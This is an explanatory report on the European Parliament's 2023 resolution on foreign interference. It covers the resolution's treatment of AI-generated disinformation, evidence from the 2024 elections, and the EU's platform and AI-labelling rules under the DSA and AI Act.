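# The European Parliament's June 2023 report on foreign interference: AI-generated disinformation and the 2024 elections

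## The report, the committee behind it and its verdict on the 2022 recommendations

The European Parliament adopted the resolution *Foreign interference in all democratic processes in the European Union, including disinformation* (the 2023 report) on 1 June 2023, a year before the European elections of June 2024. It deals with attempts by foreign states, above all Russia and China, to influence politics inside the EU through means such as social media propaganda, covert party funding, cyberattacks, bribery and the purchase of stakes in European ports. Only a few passages cover generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. The resolution follows up an earlier one of 9 March 2022 with the same title (the 2022 report).

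Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive, while misinformation is false content that people pass on without that intent. EU officials also use a broader term, foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), for manipulative, coordinated activity in the information space by foreign states or their proxies. It covers cases that neither of the other words quite fits, such as a network of fake accounts that pushes true but carefully chosen stories for a foreign government.

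Two EU laws form the background to the report. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, including disinformation and election manipulation. It entered into force in November 2022 but did not apply in full until February 2024. Lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in June 2023.

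### INGE, ING2 and the Qatar affair

Parliament set up INGE, its first special committee on foreign interference, in June 2020. Special committees are temporary and have a fixed task. In a year and a half, INGE held roughly 50 hearings with around 130 experts, according to EU Reporter (2022). Its chair, the French social democrat Raphaël Glucksmann, said the committee had worked to end the "puzzling naivety" of European elites about their enemies. Its rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through the votes, was Sandra Kalniete, a Latvian member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). The EPP Group highlighted the 2022 report's finding that Russia, China and other authoritarian states had put more than 259 million euros into interference in 33 countries.

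INGE's mandate was due to end on 23 March 2022. On 10 March, the day after adopting the 2022 report, Parliament created a follow-up committee, INGE 2 or ING2, with Kalniete again as rapporteur. *Foreign interference in EU democratic processes* (Caprile, 2023), a briefing from Parliament's research service, described the committee's aim as closing institutional and legal gaps before the 2024 elections. According to the European Parliament's press release *Foreign Interference*, ING2 members met intelligence services of the member states and the Australian government, and visited Kyiv and the NATO and EU-linked centres in Riga and Helsinki that study propaganda and hybrid threats.

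From 9 December 2022, Belgian authorities carried out arrests and searches affecting current and former members of the Parliament and their staff. The federal prosecutor suspected corruption, money laundering and participation in a criminal organisation. Foreign countries, including Qatar and Morocco, were alleged to have tried to buy influence. On 14 February 2023, Parliament widened the mandate of ING2, which had been looking at Russia and China, to include Parliament itself. It also added "the strengthening of integrity, transparency and accountability in the European Parliament" to the end of the committee's name.

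The 2023 report was ING2's mid-term report, although people often call it the final one. In the adopted text, the European Parliament labels the committee report behind it "(mid-term)", and Caprile called it the "second report", counting INGE's as the first. In paragraph 94, members wrote that they expected ING2 to produce another report, on the flaws in Parliament's own rules on ethics and corruption. Parliament adopted a resolution on that subject on 13 July 2023. The European Parliament (2024) later listed this resolution alongside the 2022 and 2023 reports in a text on new allegations of Russian interference.

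### From the draft to the vote

Kalniete's draft, the European Parliament's *Projet de rapport sur l'ingérence étrangère dans l'ensemble des processus démocratiques* (2022), is dated 14 December 2022, five days after the first arrests. The committee released it in early January. Agence Europe's *Ms Kalniete calls for more to be done to fight foreign interference* (2023) reported that the draft proposed an EU-funded Centre for Information Integrity and a shift towards treating high-risk states differently from others. EU policy had until then been "country-agnostic", applying the same rules to influence from any foreign state. Both proposals were among those that survived into the final text.

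When Kalniete presented the draft on 12 January, members liked the shift. Glucksmann said that a Norwegian fishing company does not pose the same type of danger as Gazprom. But members wanted more on Qatar. Seynaeve reports in *MEPs want to include Qatargate in foreign interference report* that the Dutch liberal Bart Groothuis wanted Parliament to have its own counter-intelligence operation, and that the Austrian social democrat Andreas Schieder suggested ING2 could serve as a committee of inquiry into the corruption cases.

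Members tabled 927 amendments, which the negotiators reduced to 159 compromises. On 26 April 2023 the committee approved the result by 27 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. Seynaeve, in *Foreign interference, MEPs call for a coordinated and ambitious European strategy*, noted that references to the Qatar affair stayed limited, as Kalniete had wanted, although the text demanded an immediate halt to work on legislation concerning Qatar and Morocco. The French text grew from 30 pages in draft to 61 in the version that went to the full Parliament, the European Parliament's *Rapport sur l'ingérence étrangère dans l'ensemble des processus démocratiques de l'Union européenne* (2023), including a minority position by Clare Daly, an Irish member of The Left. The contents page of the European Parliament's *Report on foreign interference in all democratic processes in the European Union* (2022) shows that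 Daly had filed one against that report too.

The full Parliament debated the text on 1 June 2023, together with a question about the security of the 2024 elections that Glucksmann put to the Commission on behalf of ING2 (European Parliament, 2023). Members adopted the report the same day by 469 votes to 71, with 75 abstentions.

Fewer members voted in favour than in March 2022, mostly because 78 fewer took part. The 2022 result was 552 to 81 with 60 abstentions, according to *Foreign interference in all democratic processes in the European Union, including disinformation*, a page on Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's files. Among those who voted for or against, 87% were in favour both times, but abstentions rose from about 9% of participants to about 12%. It is hard to tell why from the totals, because members voted only once, on the whole text, according to the European Parliament's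 minutes of the sitting (2023). In 2022 they had also voted separately on amendments and individual paragraphs, which showed which passages they disliked.

### What a resolution can and cannot do

The 2023 report is an own-initiative report, which means Parliament wrote it on its own motion and it is not binding. National governments therefore did not have to follow Parliament's recommendation to ban TikTok at all levels of national government. In most fields, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law, which Parliament and the Council of the EU (the national governments) then negotiate and adopt together. The Council's *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the European Parliament at its plenary part-session* (2023), an internal note on that week's 12 acts, 11 of them non-legislative, only invited the Council "to take note".

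A resolution can still be useful because it sets out a position that members can take into negotiations on legislation. Several such negotiations were open in June 2023, including one on political advertising. A resolution also prompts a reply from the Commission. The Commission replied to the 2022 report in writing on 30 August 2022, nearly six months after the vote, and the 2023 report's main disagreement is with one argument in that reply.

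The Commission took a public position on the 2023 report on 12 December 2023. Its *Defence of Democracy* (2023), a policy paper that accompanied new proposals, cites the resolution of 1 June and says that the Commission "shares many of the concerns" of Parliament, including the need for a coordinated strategy. That statement does not commit the Commission to act on those concerns. A footnote refers to a written Commission response to a resolution on foreign interference but gives no date. The 2022 and 2023 resolutions have the same title, so the footnote could mean the reply to either.

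### The verdict on the 2022 recommendations

In a statement before the committee vote, Kalniete summed up progress by saying that the EU "continues to lag behind and suffer from a fragmented approach". The report spreads its verdicts on the 2022 recommendations across different chapters instead of listing them together, and readers have to infer them from the verbs Parliament uses: "welcomes", "takes note", "regrets" or "reiterates".

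The table below lists the main ones. The first column follows Parltrack's summary of the 2022 report, except in the lobbying row, which follows the European Parliament's 2023 account of its earlier recommendations. The other columns are based on the 2023 text.

| Recommendation of 2022 | State in June 2023 | Parliament's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinated EU strategy against foreign interference | The Commission suggested that one already existed in practice | Call repeated (paragraph 3) |
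| Consider an independent European centre to analyse interference | No such centre | Call renewed, as a Centre for Information Integrity (paragraph 10) |
| Add digital election infrastructure and education systems to the list of critical entities | New law on critical entities agreed, without these two | Law welcomed, recommendation repeated (paragraph 61) |
| Stricter lobbying rules and a map of foreign funding for lobbying | Not implemented | Regret (paragraph 95) |
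| A toolbox against interference, with sanctions | Due in autumn 2022, still in preparation | Call repeated, with a specific sanctions regime for FIMI (paragraph 114) |
| Legal duties for platforms to reduce manipulation | DSA in force, not yet fully applicable | Law welcomed, platforms "still not doing enough" (paragraphs 44 and 53) |
| Public money for fact-checkers, researchers and investigative media | Some EU and national funding, fragmented and tied to projects | Fact-checking network welcomed, steadier funding requested (paragraphs 19 and 28) |

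The first row is the only one where the two institutions disagreed about the facts. In recital A, the European Parliament reports the Commission's reply that the EU institutions already coordinated with one another in several ways, and that this amounted to a "de facto" strategy. The Commission could cite a 2020 action plan for democracy and a network of national election authorities. In 2022, the EU institutions had also run a joint exercise to test their response to a hybrid campaign, which mixes, for example, cyberattacks with propaganda.

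In paragraph 3, Parliament answers, in effect, that a collection of coordinated activities is not a strategy. Members wanted shared goals, a single focal point for investigations and responses, clear mandates, secure funding, and indicators to check whether the money had achieved anything. They had some evidence for their complaint about isolated efforts. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, had concluded that the EU's media literacy projects were fragmented and lacked a coherent overall strategy, and that many had not shown sufficient scale and reach. The other institutions had also left Parliament out of the joint exercise of 2022. The auditors' finding covers only one policy field, but it is the closest the text comes to independent evidence on this point.

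On other recommendations, the dispute was over speed or scope. Parliament welcomed the directive on critical entities, which obliges member states to make essential services more resilient, and NIS2, the EU's revised cybersecurity directive. Neither gave election systems the status that the 2022 report had asked for, so members repeated the request in paragraph 61 and, in different words, in paragraph 79. The FIMI toolbox, meant to complement the EU's existing toolboxes for hybrid and cyber threats, was late.

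The measures that Parliament welcomed had progressed to different degrees. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, was helping to set up a centre where institutions, platforms and civil society could share evidence of FIMI in a common format. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, would soon have hubs covering every member state. The Commission had also proposed a law to protect journalists from abusive lawsuits and another, the European Media Freedom Act, on the independence of the media, but neither had been adopted yet.

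It is also doubtful how much of this the 2022 report caused. The Commission proposed NIS2 in December 2020. The agreement that strengthened the EU's lobbying register, which members welcome in paragraph 98, dates from 20 May 2021, ten months before they adopted the 2022 recommendations. The 2023 report does not distinguish between what the EU did because Parliament asked and what it was doing anyway.

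It also does not distinguish refusal from delay. Sixteen of the 140 paragraphs contain a "reiterated" call or recommendation, and the word is used both for the strategy, which the Commission thought it already had, and for the toolbox, which officials were still preparing. The two votes were less than fifteen months apart. NIS2 took about two years from proposal to adoption, and at that pace a law recommended in 2022 could hardly have been adopted by June 2023. An unfinished item in the table is therefore weak evidence that anyone had ignored Parliament.

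The larger gap is that the 2023 report records which measures existed, with very little on whether any of them had an effect. Members asked for performance indicators for the agencies and civil society groups that the EU would fund, but used none themselves. In recital CD they concede that nobody had properly evaluated, at EU level, how well existing instruments strengthen society's resilience. They also concede that independent researchers lacked the data to judge the platforms' campaigns warning users about false claims in advance, and that there was too little data to tell whether the platforms' limits on advertising next to disinformation were working. The 2022 report had listed "evaluations and ex post impact assessments of the legislation adopted so far" among the building blocks of its strategy, so the missing evaluation was another recommendation that the EU had not carried out, though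 members did not count it as one.

Paragraph 95, on lobbying, contains the plainest verdict and the most awkward one for Parliament. Members regretted that stricter transparency rules and the mapping of foreign money behind EU lobbying "have not yet been implemented", but did not address the regret to anyone in particular. Parliament was partly responsible for the failure, because it writes its own rules of conduct and the lobbying register rests on an agreement between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. By the time of the vote, Belgian prosecutors had been investigating some members of Parliament for almost six months.

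## The warning about generative AI and what happened in the 2024 elections

The 2023 report discusses generative AI in two paragraphs and two recitals, which are the lettered statements of fact and concern that come before the numbered requests. In recital AB, the European Parliament warned that the technology could let malicious actors produce and spread more disinformation, "cheaper and at a greater speed", with especially severe effects in countries that lack the resources to respond. Recital AO begins with Russian propaganda on social media and then turns to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Members wrote that malicious use was making these models an increasingly important tool for propaganda, but they also expected AI to be crucial for discovering and countering manipulated stories.

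The requests are less detailed. In the single sentence of paragraph 43, members asked the Commission, national governments and technology companies to work together and put more resources into "regulatory and technological remedies to AI-powered disinformation". They gave no sum or deadline and did not mention the AI Act, on which Parliament adopted its negotiating position two weeks later. In paragraph 127, which is mostly about a UN code of conduct, they also asked platforms to include ways of reducing the risks from AI. The remaining mentions of AI concern industrial policy and China, including the worry that Beijing was directly funding European AI researchers.

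The terms "deepfake" (AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic) and "synthetic media" do not appear in the report. The closest passage is paragraph 56, where members worried about footage made with video games to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine. The passages on AI do not mention elections. In recitals AW and AX, members expected more interference before the 2024 European elections but did not connect it with AI.

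### How AI got into the text

Kalniete's draft came two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and neither its recitals nor its chapter on platforms mentions AI. Members could table amendments until 31 January 2023, according to committee minutes from the European Parliament (2023). The full Parliament did not amend the text, so the committee must have added recitals AB and AO and paragraph 43 in early 2023.

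That timing may explain why members named ChatGPT but not AI-generated pictures or sound. In March 2023, however, an AI-generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat fooled many people, and by the debate on 1 June several speakers were thinking about fake images and voices.

Kalniete told the chamber that people could still identify fakes, but that AI would make disinformation "much more difficult to recognise", according to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2023). That claim is not in the resolution. Włodzimierz Cimoszewicz, a Polish social democrat, spoke of fake photos and videos "nearly indistinguishable from reality" and wanted an AI Act that would not be obsolete the day it was adopted. Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish social democrat, feared that false images and voices would be manufactured to seem truthful. Only Karol Karski, a Polish conservative,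 used the word "deepfakes", in a written statement. Věra Jourová, who answered for the Commission, spoke twice without mentioning AI.

Caprile had gone further in the briefing for the vote, expecting language models to increase the reach and effectiveness of foreign interference in an "exponential – and as yet unknown – manner". Parliament predicted that disinformation would become cheaper and more plentiful. Kalniete added that people would find it harder to recognise, and Caprile that it would work better. Each of these predictions could be true without the others.

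### Cheaper, but how much more of it?

The prediction about cost has the strongest support. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) examines DCWeekly, a Russia-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023, its operators began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles from other media. The site then published more articles on a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive and credible as the older ones.

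More articles do not guarantee more readers. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI reported that it had acted against five campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience through its tools. OpenAI sees only what passes through its own systems and has a commercial interest in reassuring findings, but outside counts from the 2024 elections support its conclusion.

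AI-generated disinformation accounted for only a single-digit percentage of fact-checks in the European Digital Media Observatory's monthly counts around the European elections of June 2024. *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (Alan Turing Institute, 2024) identified 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election of July 2024 and 11 in the European and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they had changed a result.

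Neither count measures volume very well. Fact-checkers choose what to check, and they are more likely to notice a strange-looking picture than a paragraph that a language model wrote. A count of viral cases leaves out the mass of cheaply produced material that hardly anyone shared, which is what recital AB is about, though such material is unlikely to have mattered much. Both counts also come from Europe, so they cannot be used to test the claim that countries with fewer resources would suffer most.

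Some of the clearest uses of generative AI in 2024 came from domestic political parties rather than foreign states. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms and algorithms, examined the campaigns of French parties before the European and parliamentary elections. In *Artificial Elections* (2024), it reported about 50 cases of unlabelled AI-generated images. The parties that posted them on their own accounts included the far-right National Rally, Reconquête and Les Patriotes. Several of the images dramatised immigration.

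Such images fall largely outside a report on foreign interference. In paragraph 116, members asked how to counter influencers and politicians inside the EU, but their examples were people who promote disinformation on behalf of high-risk states. They came closer in paragraph 70, which notes that politicians and governments sometimes use disinformation themselves. There they asked the Commission for a code of good practice on social media for public representatives, but did not connect that request with AI.

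Recital AB also assumes a malicious actor, but chatbots can mislead voters without one. For *Generative AI and elections* (2023), AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about the October 2023 elections in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. Roughly a third of the answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates, outdated lists of candidates and invented scandals. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation, tested chatbots from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft in ten languages before the European elections. Its report, *Are Chatbots Misinforming Us About the European Elections? Yes.* (2024), found that they often got the voting process wrong. These audits did not measure how many voters asked chatbots such questions, or whether anyone missed a deadline because of a wrong answer. The products have also changed a great deal since,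 so the error rates are a poor guide to current chatbots.

### The Slovak recording

The most cited case came four months after Parliament's vote. Two days before Slovakia's election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread online in which two voices seemed to discuss rigging the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. The voices sounded like Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper *Denník N*. Both denied that the conversation took place, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation.

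Šimečka was a member of the European Parliament. The Parliament's record shows that his own report, on sexual harassment, had gone to a vote on the same morning as Kalniete's. In the debate that morning, Vladimír Bilčík, a fellow Slovak from the EPP, had complained that conspiracy theories were so widespread in some member states that citizens could not work out what was true. He added that Slovakia would vote within months.

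Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, won with about 23% of the vote, against 18% for Progressive Slovakia. Some commentators concluded that a deepfake had swung the election. One argument for this was that Progressive Slovakia had led in polls just before the vote, but it also led in exit polls of people who had already voted. The recording could not easily have made people misreport a vote they had just cast, so at least part of the surprise came from polling error. A small effect remains possible because nobody measured how many voters heard the recording, believed it and changed their minds.

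In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) describe the context of the recording: low trust in institutions, prominent politicians who spread false claims themselves, and an audience already receptive to pro-Russian stories. If they are right, most of the problem would have remained without the recording.

The case only partly supports Kalniete's claim about recognition. Fact-checkers identified the recording as suspicious, but they had little time to respond because it appeared during the 48-hour campaign silence that Slovak law imposes before a vote, when the media could say little about it. Language may have added to the problem. In recital AE, members had already complained that platforms employed too few reviewers and fact-checkers for smaller languages.

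Experimental evidence on AI-generated text appeared almost as soon as Kalniete spoke. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, showed 697 people a mixture of true and false tweets, some written by people and some by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Participants could not tell which tweets GPT-3 had written, and they were somewhat worse at recognising a false tweet as false when it came from GPT-3. Only the second result bears directly on disinformation, because a reader who cannot tell who wrote a tweet may still know that it is untrue.

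### Were the fears overblown?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) thought so before most of the 2024 elections had taken place. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, they argued that false content was plentiful long before generative AI, and that most people saw little of it while a small, strongly partisan minority consumed most of it. If that minority already has as much as it wants, extra supply will find few new readers. They also doubted that more realistic fakes would change much, because propagandists could already edit photographs or pass off an old video as new. The video-game footage in paragraph 56, for example, needed no AI. They had similar doubts about messages that AI tailors to each reader, because there is only weak evidence that targeted political advertising persuades people.

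Clare Daly had made a blunter version of the argument in the debate on 1 June, telling members that if Russia had meddled in the 2016 votes, "it had no effect". No one can establish that, because studies that find no effect on voting usually cannot rule out a small one, which can decide a close election.

Harms beyond the election result are a better reply to the sceptics than close elections. Members wrote in recital BA that foreign interference often aims to destroy long-term confidence in democratic institutions, not only to change a particular result. Vote counts don't measure that kind of harm. The Alan Turing Institute found few viral cases but still worried about people who could no longer tell whether genuine political content was real. A forged recording also harms the people whose voices it imitates, whatever the election result.

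The sceptics have the stronger case on whether AI-generated content changed the outcome of the 2024 elections. The known cases were few, and no study has tied one to a shift in votes large enough to alter a result. Even Romania's presidential election was annulled mainly over suspicions about a coordinated TikTok campaign and its funding.

Campaigns have since used the technology more openly. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom turned out to be behind a Facebook page that posted AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the Green and Labour alliance. Wilders apologised. In Ireland the same month, days before the presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She won with about 63% of the vote. Before Hungary's April 2026 election, the governing party Fidesz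 and its allies circulated AI-generated videos attacking the opposition leader, Péter Magyar. The Dutch and Hungarian material came from domestic politicians, as the French images had in 2024.

### Persuasion in conversation

The sceptical argument is weakest where it relies on evidence about advertisements and posts, because a chatbot, unlike either of these, can answer objections. Researchers have now tested what difference this makes.

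*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) describes experiments in which chatbots argued for a leading candidate in conversations with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the Canadian and Polish experiments, supporters of the other side moved by roughly 10 percentage points, far more than political advertising usually achieves. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money, which are harder to dismiss than changed answers on a questionnaire.

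People in these experiments had agreed to take part and gave the chatbot their attention, and a covert campaign can't count on either. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment closer to a covert campaign, with 3,160 participants. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot argued against the user's view of it without disclosing that it was trying to persuade. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

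The gap between 1 and 21 is a reason not to infer election effects from laboratory results. To change a result, a campaign has to get enough undecided or persuadable voters into a conversation and keep them there, and the effect has to last until polling day. Opponents can use the same tools, which would cancel some of the effect. But more than a billion people now use AI, and a shift of 1 point across a large share of an electorate could matter in a close race. That would require a change in views about economic policy to carry over to votes, which Velez and colleagues did not test.

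The reassuring counts from 2024 do not settle this question either, because fact-checkers and the Alan Turing Institute were looking for posts, images and recordings that circulated in public. They would not see a private conversation with a chatbot unless the user shared it.

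## Duties of online platforms and the labelling of AI-generated content

Members of Parliament asked much more of online platforms than of AI companies. In recital Z and paragraph 42, the European Parliament traced disinformation to how platforms make money. Platforms sell advertising based on personal data, so they earn more when users stay longer and react more. Algorithms that rank posts by the reactions they attract favour divisive and extreme opinions over factual reporting. On this account, a platform spreads disinformation even if none of its staff want it to, and removing individual posts does not remove the cause.

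Members cited no research for this, and experiments published since support it only in part. Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms but saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved posts hostile to political opponents up or down in people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US campaign. Within ten days, participants' feelings towards the other party shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Ranking does seem to affect how people see their opponents, but switching the algorithm off does not solve the problem of disinformation.

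### The demands and what became of them

In paragraph 46, members wanted platforms to moderate content in all official EU languages, as well as local languages and dialects, and to pay for more fact-checking. The DSA sets no minimum number of moderators, but it requires the largest platforms to publish how many they have for each official language, which at least exposes the gaps. In its first such report, in late 2023, X listed 2,294 moderators for English, 81 for German, and none for several other EU languages. Companies have since moved away from what Parliament wanted on fact-checking. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube, and Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States, though not in the EU.

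The request in paragraph 52 for researchers' access to data and a record of deleted posts came closest to being met. Since September 2023, a public Commission database has collected the platforms' reasons for removing or restricting posts, but not the posts themselves. Approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms through national regulators since 29 October 2025, more than a year too late to study the 2024 elections as they happened.

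Members also wanted people to be able to sue a platform that fails to take down false content, "in particular when they are targeted by it" (paragraph 59). The DSA already let users claim compensation for damage caused by a platform's breach of the law. But many falsehoods are legal, and the DSA does not oblige platforms to remove legal content, so the target of such a falsehood usually has no breach to sue over. The EU has not created the wider right members wanted.

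### Twitter leaves the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice on Disinformation is a set of voluntary commitments by platforms, advertising companies, fact-checkers and others, for example to stop disinformation sites from earning advertising money. In recital AA, members complained that the Code contained no binding rules and let companies choose their own commitments.

In the debate on 1 June, before the vote, Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Green, told the chamber that Twitter had left the Code six days earlier, according to the European Parliament's record. Paragraph 51, whose wording the committee had settled in April, still described the company as a signatory and said that its change of ownership, Elon Musk's takeover of 2022, should not affect its commitments. Bart Groothuis pointed out that from August the DSA would let the Commission fine Twitter up to 6% of its yearly revenue, and he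 urged the Commission to "set an example".

In paragraphs 53 and 57, the European Parliament asked for the Code to become a code of conduct under the DSA, with compulsory audits. Members cited Article 28, the audit rule in the Commission's 2020 proposal. That rule is Article 37 in the final law, where Article 28 covers child protection. The Commission endorsed the change to the Code on 13 February 2025 and it took effect on 1 July 2025, so independent auditors now check every year whether the large platforms keep the commitments they signed.

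Joining is still voluntary, however, and X has not rejoined. Around the time the Code became stricter, but before the audits began, the platforms that stayed also reduced their commitments by almost a third, according to a count by Democracy Reporting International.

Parliament's harshest proposal, to suspend platforms that systematically break the Code, did not become law. Under the DSA, a court can temporarily suspend a service only as a last resort, and only if a persistent, serious infringement involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

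### Enforcing the DSA

The Commission opened its first formal DSA case, against X, in December 2023. On 5 December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, the first fine under the law. Two of the three grounds match complaints in the 2023 report. X sold "verified" check marks in a way that misled users about who was behind an account, a practice members had criticised in paragraph 50, and it obstructed researchers' access to public data. The third ground was X's defective advertising archive.

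None of the three is about disinformation itself. By early 2026, the Commission had not fined any platform for failing to reduce disinformation or risks to elections, although it had opened cases on those subjects against X, Meta and TikTok, the last over Romania's presidential election. Such cases are harder to prove than a faulty advertising archive, which anyone can check. The DSA lets platforms choose "reasonable" and "proportionate" measures against systemic risks, and the Commission has to show that the chosen measures were inadequate.

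In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation into X, this time over its built-in chatbot, Grok, which users had employed to make sexualised images of real people. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the AI Act to ban AI systems designed to produce such images without consent, and those that lack reasonable safeguards against it. It also gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of supervising AI systems built into very large platforms, so the Commission now oversees chatbots like Grok under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

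### Where the rule on AI labels came from

In the 2023 report, members requested labels only for online political advertisements (paragraph 77). The rule on labelling AI-generated content came from earlier texts. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, required people who used AI to make deepfakes to disclose it. Article 35 of the DSA, adopted in October 2022, lists measures that the largest platforms can take against systemic risks, including marking deepfakes prominently and giving users a simple way to flag them. Platforms may choose other measures if they work.

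Věra Jourová had not mentioned AI in the debate of 1 June, but on 5 June 2023 she asked the signatories of the Code of Practice to recognise AI-generated content and label it clearly for users. Twitter had just left the Code. On 14 June, Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Members wanted the makers of generative models to disclose that content was AI-generated, and anyone publishing a deepfake to name its creator where possible. Negotiators later dropped the requirement to name the creator.

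As the AI Act would come too late for the European elections, the Commission relied on the DSA. Its election guidelines of 26 March 2024 recommended that the largest platforms label deepfakes clearly and that services that generate content add watermarks. The guidelines were not binding, but a platform that ignored them had to be able to show that its own measures were effective. Labelling during the elections therefore depended on these guidelines, issued ten weeks earlier, and on the parties' own promises.

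The binding rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus deferred only one part of it, giving AI systems already on the market by that date until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The Omnibus also delayed most duties for high-risk AI systems, including those intended to influence how people vote, until December 2027.

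### Who must mark and who must label

Under Article 50, providers, the companies that offer an AI system under their own name, must mark its text, images, audio and video with a signal that software can read. Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use the system, must label deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear. They cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Providers of chatbots must also tell users that they are talking to an AI, but this duty does not require them to disclose any attempt by the chatbot to change users' political views.

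The legal definition of a deepfake is wider than the everyday one. It covers content that resembles "existing" persons, places or events, which the Commission interprets to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic picture of invented migrants on an invented beach could therefore need a label, as could some of the images that French parties posted in 2024, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. The definition applies whether or not the publisher meant to deceive anyone.

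The exceptions are also wide:

- Private individuals do not have to label deepfakes that they make for purely personal, non-professional purposes, even if they share them on social media.
- AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone also takes editorial responsibility for it. If either condition is missing, the label is compulsory.
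- Plainly artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a discreet notice that does not spoil them.
- Tools that merely help with standard editing, or that do not substantially change what the user puts in, need not mark their output.

Platforms that only carry other people's posts are not deployers either. The European Commission "strongly encouraged" them to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act does not require them to. This is a weakness because a mark in a file helps voters only if the platform reads it and shows them a notice.

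On 10 June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code that sets out the technical details. Under the code, providers should combine several kinds of mark, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Metadata is information attached to a file, and it is lost in a screenshot. A watermark such as Google's SynthID is embedded in the image or sound itself and is harder to remove. Deployers can use free icons, with separate ones for deepfakes, fully AI-generated content and partly altered content, as Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026) reports. Companies that prefer their own methods must show that these protect people equally well.

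By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories to the code. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral had signed as providers. TikTok and xAI, the company behind Grok, were not on the list. The 219 organisations that signed the part for deployers included news sites, advertising agencies and the European Court of Auditors. No political party had signed that part, although parties produced some of the best-known AI images of recent campaigns.

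A breach of the marking or labelling duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement has barely begun. Poland's AI office started work on 28 October 2026, and common technical standards for marking were still unfinished when the grace period ended, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

### One video, first as a post and then as an advertisement

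Suppose a party uses a commercial AI tool to make a realistic video in which a rival leader admits to planning secret pension cuts, and posts it on its own account a week before an election.

The company behind the tool must put a machine-readable mark in the file, and the party must label the video visibly, at the latest when a viewer first sees it. The European Commission's examples of deepfakes include a nearly identical case, an AI-generated video of someone resembling a politician making a speech. If an advertising agency made the video and the party had no say in whether or how it used AI, the agency must label it instead. The label could be more discreet if the video were satire that viewers could not mistake for anything else. A label does not make the video lawful, and the rival could still sue for defamation under national law.

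The DSA requires a very large platform to manage the risk to the election, and prominent marking is one way to do so. The platform has no duty under the AI Act to label this post. If an ordinary supporter had made the video at home and posted it unprompted, only the toolmaker would have had duties under the AI Act.

If a party pays to promote an AI-generated video of a rival, all these duties still apply, and the EU regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, adds more. The advertisement must carry a notice that it is political, naming the sponsor and the election it relates to and stating whether the platform targeted it at particular people. Viewers must also be able to find out how much the party spent. The regulation requires the viewer's explicit consent for targeting by personal data and forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as religion or political opinions.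 The advertising notice shows who paid for the video, while the separate AI label shows that the rival never said those words. The regulation covers the use of AI to select the audience but has no rule on its use to generate the images.

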